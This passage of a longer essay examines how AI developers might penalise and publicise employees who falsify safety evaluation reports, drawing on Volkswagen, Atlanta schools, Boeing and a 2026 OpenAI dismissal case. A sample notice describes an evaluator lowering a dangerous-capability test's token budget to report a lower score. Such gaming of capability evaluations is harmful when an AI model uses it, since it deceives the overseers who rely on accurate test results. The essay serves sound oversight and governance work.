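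A panel can limit this damage by calling a case at 48% "not proved" rather than "unfounded", which implies that the colleague made it up. HHS protects anyone who reasonably believed an allegation when making it, whatever the outcome, but doesn't require an institution to tell them whether an inquiry led to an investigation. A developer should at least tell the colleague that it checked the report and corrected the score, because Reason found that few things discourage reporting more than the impression that nothing comes of it.

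## Punishing individuals as an example to others

Once a panel finds that someone falsified a report, the company must choose a penalty and decide who will hear about it. Both choices affect the colleagues who learn of the case. Criminologists call the effect of a punishment on people other than the offender "general deterrence".

### From a correction to a prison sentence

The mildest penalties cost the falsifier some standing, and the harshest cost her liberty.

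| Penalty | Who can impose it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A correction that names the author | The company | A reckless statement that changed no decision |
| Loss of authority to sign reports | The company | Recklessness, or a manager who pressed for a result |
| Loss of a bonus or unvested shares | The company, if the contract allows it | Knowing falsification by someone who profited |
| Dismissal | The company | Knowing falsification that could have changed a decision |
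| A ban from the industry | A regulator or licensing body | Serious or repeated falsification |
| Prosecution | The state | A lie that broke the criminal law |

Taking away an employee's authority to sign off reports deserves more use than it probably gets. It removes the opportunity to falsify another report, the company can reverse it after a year, and a colleague deciding whether to speak up is unlikely to think it cruel. An industry ban is harder to arrange because nobody licenses AI evaluators. Developers could tell one another why someone left, but a shared blacklist would expose them to lawsuits and give the people on it no chance to defend themselves.

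Any of these penalties can be exemplary, meaning that whoever imposes it hopes to deter others. The company can publicise the case, punish more severely than usual, or choose a senior person to punish. Extra severity is the hardest of these to defend, because it punishes the person partly for what other people might do. Choosing a senior person is fair if the company would also punish a junior one for the same act.

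### How one case could change everyone's estimate

Suppose an engineer can't tell whether her company checks reports seriously and catches 20% of the false ones, or checks only for show and catches 2%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she puts her chance of being caught at 11%. That is below the 14% at which she would break even if she gained $100,000 when not caught and lost $600,000 when caught.

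Then the company announces that it has caught one of her colleagues falsifying a report. A company that checks seriously is ten times as likely to catch any given false report as one that doesn't, so she now thinks the odds are ten to one that hers checks seriously. Her estimate of the chance of being caught rises to about 18%, and falsifying is no longer worth the risk, even though the company has added no checks.

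Punishing a colleague as an example deters an employee only if she learns something about the checks from his case. If he was caught because he boasted at a party, she learns not to boast. She also has to believe that he was guilty, or she may conclude that the company punishes people it dislikes. Her later experience must not contradict the announcement either. If she hears of eight false reports that nobody caught, her estimate of the chance of being caught falls back to just under 14%. The punishment therefore works by publicising checks that already exist, and its effect fades if they don't.

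Harsher punishment would deter a staff member by lowering the chance of being caught at which falsifying a report stops being worthwhile, not by making her think she is more likely to be caught. However, research on sentencing suggests that the effect of extra severity is often small.

### Volkswagen's engineers and executives

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-documented case of courts punishing individuals for rigging a test. Engineers at the Volkswagen group programmed diesel cars to limit emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road, and American regulators exposed this in September 2015.

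American courts acted first, sentencing James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who had pleaded guilty and helped prosecutors, to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine in August 2017. Prosecutors had asked for three years. The judge said he hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives in the industry. That December he sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years and a $400,000 fine. Schmidt had told the judge he felt his own company had misused him.

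German courts took much longer. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, once head of diesel engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former engine electronics manager, received two years and seven months, according to Newser's *4 Ex-VW Execs Involved in 'Dieselgate' Hear Their Fates* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. DW reported that the trial alone lasted almost four years. An engineer who was a student when the scandal broke could have been nearly ten years into her career before she learned of these sentences.

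The most senior person convicted was Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig* reports that his sentence of 21 months, suspended, and a payment of €1.1 million became final in December 2025. The court found that he had stopped selling the cars far too late, though he had not started the manipulation. Like Stadler, two other defendants confessed and received suspended sentences. Wolfgang Hatz, a former head of engine development, received two years and had to pay €400,000. A department head whom German reports call P. received 21 months and had to pay €50,000.

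The same report describes how the pressure reached the engineers. The company's technicians had miscalculated the size of the tanks for an exhaust-cleaning fluid, and fitting bigger ones would have been costly. Volkswagen wanted to conquer the American market with "clean diesel", and developers were short of time. P. demanded "intelligent solutions" from his staff. His conviction shows that a court can punish a manager who passes pressure down, but demanding the impossible is not a crime, and the court convicted him because he had helped to get the illegal software installed.

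Martin Winterkorn, who ran the group, resigned within days of the exposure. The Braunschweig court separated his case from the four managers' because of his health, and his was still suspended when they were convicted, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. He has denied wrongdoing.

Volkswagen also sought money from its former executives. In 2021 it agreed to accept €11.2 million from Winterkorn and €4.1 million from Stadler, with insurers covering most of the €288 million total, as cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* reports. Lawyers for the shareholders said that about €300 million of damage had been attributed to Stadler, so he would have paid for little more than 1% of it. Volkswagen replied that he could not afford more. A court overturned his settlement in October 2026 because the company had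 not told shareholders enough about his wealth. Much of his €4.1 million was to come from severance pay that he would receive only if no criminal case against him ended in a guilty verdict, so his conviction has probably cost him more than the court's own penalty did.

It is hard to measure whether these sentences deterred anyone, but the case of Daihatsu is discouraging. Its staff went on falsifying crash tests until 2023, throughout the Volkswagen scandal and for six years after an American judge sent two Volkswagen employees to prison. They worked in a different country on a different kind of test, and may never have thought they were doing the same thing. Punishing individuals as an example can deter others only if they recognise that their own conduct is similar.

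### A metallurgist, a school district and a pilot

Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for the hulls of US Navy submarines. Between 1985 and 2017 she falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 castings, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. She told investigators she had thought it was stupid to require a test at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. She pleaded guilty to major fraud against the United States, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

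Prosecutors found no evidence that her managers knew before May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered records. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million in a settlement, and the Navy had to spend more on inspecting and maintaining its submarines. The case is an awkward example because it shows dishonest testers both that they could go to prison and that someone falsified results for 32 years before a colleague noticed.

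In Atlanta, state investigators reported in 2011 that 178 teachers and administrators at 44 schools had taken part in cheating on standardised tests, often by erasing pupils' wrong answers and filling in the right ones. The investigators blamed unreasonable targets and a culture of fear. Prosecutors charged 35 people under a racketeering law better known for its use against organised crime. Most pleaded guilty. Twelve went to trial, and in April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of them.

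The judge gave three regional directors 20 years each, seven of them in prison. About two weeks later he cut this to ten years, three of them in prison, because he was no longer comfortable with the original sentence. Many people in the city had been shocked to see educators treated like gangsters, and the public argument had moved from the altered tests to the punishment. Beverly Hall, the superintendent who set the targets and earned more than $500,000 in bonuses, was among those charged. She denied any part in the cheating and died of cancer before her trial.

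Prosecutors accused Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him how they had changed the software, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining counts of wire fraud.

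Boeing had already agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, in an agreement that attributed the deception to two of its technical pilots. Prosecutors did not charge any executives. Staff at other companies could reasonably conclude that prosecutors will charge whoever wrote the messages. An acquittal undoes much of the intended deterrent effect, as it should if the person was innocent.

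| Case | People convicted | The people at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen group | Engineers, development managers and Audi's chief executive | The case against the group's chief executive stalled because of his health |
| Submarine steel | Elaine Thomas | Prosecutors found no evidence that managers knew |
| Atlanta schools | Teachers and administrators up to regional director | The superintendent died before trial |
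| Boeing | Nobody | Prosecutors charged no executive, and the company paid |

Punishment rarely reached the people who created the pressure, and this was only partly due to chance. A prosecutor has to prove what an executive knew, and an executive can set an impossible target without knowing how his staff meet it. A company can avoid this problem by forbidding managers to ask for a particular result. If the head of a launch falsely attests that he never asked for one, the company can punish him for that statement.

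### What bystanders do

The best evidence in favour of exemplary punishment comes from China. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2019), in *Punish One, Teach a Hundred*, studied listed companies that had guaranteed loans to related firms, a common way for controlling owners to drain money from a company. When the regulator punished one company for this, similar companies that it had not punished cut their own guarantees. State-owned companies cut them more than private ones, especially where the chief executive had more of a career to protect. They also reacted more to cases with more press coverage, even though the details of every case were public.

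The last finding supports publicity in particular, since these companies could already have looked up everything in the coverage. But the people who reacted were executives, who could reverse a visible policy with one decision. Guarantees appear in the accounts, so a company that kept issuing them after the warning would have been easy to catch. An engineer who weakened the elicitation in a test left no such trace, and might see no reason for alarm.

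A British case gave the opposite result. In March 1973, a court in Birmingham sentenced a 16-year-old, Paul Storey, to 20 years' detention for his part in a violent mugging. The sentence was far above the usual level, and newspapers across the country covered it for weeks. Baxter and Nuttall (1975), in *Severe sentences*, looked for a fall in muggings afterwards and found none. Their figures count only offences known to the police. The publicity may have led more victims to come forward, which could have hidden a small fall, but probably not a large one.

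The two studies differ in many ways, including the type of offender, so no explanation is certain. The most plausible is that the Chinese punishments showed companies that the regulator was looking at loan guarantees, while the Birmingham sentence gave muggers no reason to think the police were any more likely to catch them. If so, an AI developer deters more staff by announcing how it caught a falsifier than by punishing her more harshly.

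### How an example can backfire

Punishing one person harshly as an example gives others who have already falsified something a stronger reason to hide it. If the company dismisses an engineer for concealing three solved tasks and refers her to prosecutors, another engineer who has done the same has little more to lose by deleting the log as well. A scale of penalties avoids this if the company reserves the harshest for people who invent results or destroy evidence.

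Harsher penalties may also make colleagues less willing to report. If four colleagues each have a 10% chance of reporting the engineer, she has a 34% chance of being caught, and with a $600,000 penalty she expects to lose about $206,000. If the company doubles the penalty, each colleague's chance of reporting her might fall to 4% because they don't want to ruin her life over three tasks. She would then have a 15% chance of being caught and expect to lose about $181,000, so the harsher policy would deter her less.

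There is good evidence that people hold back in this way when deciding someone's guilt. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) used records from London's central criminal court in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found that juries became more willing to convict people of an offence when Parliament abolished the death penalty for it. An engineer's colleagues are under less pressure than a jury to reach a verdict, because they can stay silent.

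The third danger is scapegoating. A company that wants to make an example of someone quickly will look for a person whose guilt is easy to show, usually whoever typed the false number. Managers then treat the matter as closed. Staff who know that the launch manager asked for "a cheaper run" will conclude that the rules protect managers. The panel should therefore report on everyone who influenced the result before the company announces any penalty, even if this delays the announcement by a month.

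### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals are among the most visible punishments at an AI developer so far, though they did not involve falsified reports. They matter here because people across the industry heard about the penalty but almost nobody could say what the offence was.

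Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to persuade developers not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had signed a letter that called for slower AI development. All three had publicly criticised the industry's direction.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the firings. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR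 had hired to help with its investigation. A week later, the company summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had handled the information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October the company added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' own account. In the same statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces in full, OpenAI said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

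The researchers say they were each given a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He points out that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first.

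Wang says the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. According to the account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

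Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is true. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without confirming the design it wants to protect, and the researchers have an incentive to leave out anything that reflects badly on them. Even Balesni allowed for an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes his hope that it was only a "badly executed investigation", made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep.

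thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. In April 2024 it had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, by his own account, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. If managers drew the same conclusion, they had a reason to say less the next time.

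In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, published on 8 October, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to read its models' reasoning, and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on contact with outsiders "so that no one has to guess". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, was more critical, noting that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House promise to work with outside evaluators.

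Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. In late November, thezvi could still describe the alleged offence only as "some form of inappropriate sharing of information".

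By then OpenAI had published its terms for outside assessors. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo Research team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. The terms partly answer the letter's question about where the limits are, but they are poorly suited to someone who wants to report her own manager.

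Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey. But the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the firings. An engineer there who wants to tell an assessor that her team lead changed a score may think the company probably fired the three for a real leak. Even a small chance that it fired Korbak merely for being too open with METR still gives her a reason to keep quiet, because she would risk her job and gain nothing by speaking up.

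When staff are punished for an unstated offence, their colleagues avoid whatever they imagine the offence to be. If OpenAI wanted to stop people from leaking model designs, it may have succeeded, but it may also have discouraged the conversations through which an evaluator would learn of a falsified report. It could have limited this effect without publishing secrets by giving each of the three written reasons and a chance to appeal to someone outside the chain of command. A board committee could then have examined the evidence and told staff which rule each person broke and whether talking to METR had any part in the decision.

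### Publishing a sanction so that staff learn the rule

American research regulators have a good model for punishing individuals as an example to others. When the Office of Research Integrity, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, finds misconduct, it publishes a notice that names the scientist, lists the papers or grant applications involved, and explains exactly what the scientist falsified, often down to the specific image relabelled. The notice also states the penalty and how long it lasts. Other scientists who read it can tell whether their own work resembles the misconduct described.

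A developer's notice to its staff could be shorter. If the panel found that the evaluator had cut the token budget knowingly, the notice about her might read as follows.

> An evaluator lowered the token budget for a dangerous-capability test from 200,000 to 40,000 after a trial run scored 37%. Her report gave the score as 21% and the budget as 200,000, and left out the trial run. We found this when a second team re-ran the test after a random draw. The correct score is 38%. The panel found that she knew the report was false, and she has lost her job and her unvested shares. She appealed, and a board committee with no stake in the launch upheld the finding. A launch manager who had seen the 37% and asked her to "try again" has lost this year's bonus and may not sign reports for two years. Using a smaller budget is allowed if the evaluator discloses it in the report. Two other evaluators who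 had used the wrong budget by mistake corrected their reports and kept their pay.

The notice's paragraph on what the company did not punish may matter most, because honest staff learn from it that they are safe. The sentence on detection should describe the check without revealing how the company chooses what to check. If a colleague's tip started the case, the notice should omit the tip and mention only the records that proved the falsification.

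The notice above doesn't name the evaluator. Her own team will know who she is, and the rest of the staff can learn the rule without her name. Publishing it would follow her for decades and might expose the company to a defamation claim. The case for naming senior people is stronger. Everyone will notice a vice-president's departure, and if the company thanks him for his service, staff will learn that it keeps quiet about misconduct by senior people. The company should publish a notice soon after the decision, but only once any appeal is over, because a notice is much harder to withdraw than to delay.

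Some cases will involve information kept secret even from most employees. The company can still name the type of information, the rule broken and the act. For example, it can say that someone sent an unreleased model's design to an outsider without permission. If it cannot safely say even that much, it should not use the case as an example.

Whoever publishes the notice can check whether it worked by asking 20 employees, a week later, what the company punished and what they are still free to do. If half of them say the evaluator lost her job for reporting a low score, they have learned the wrong lesson, and the company should correct the notice promptly.
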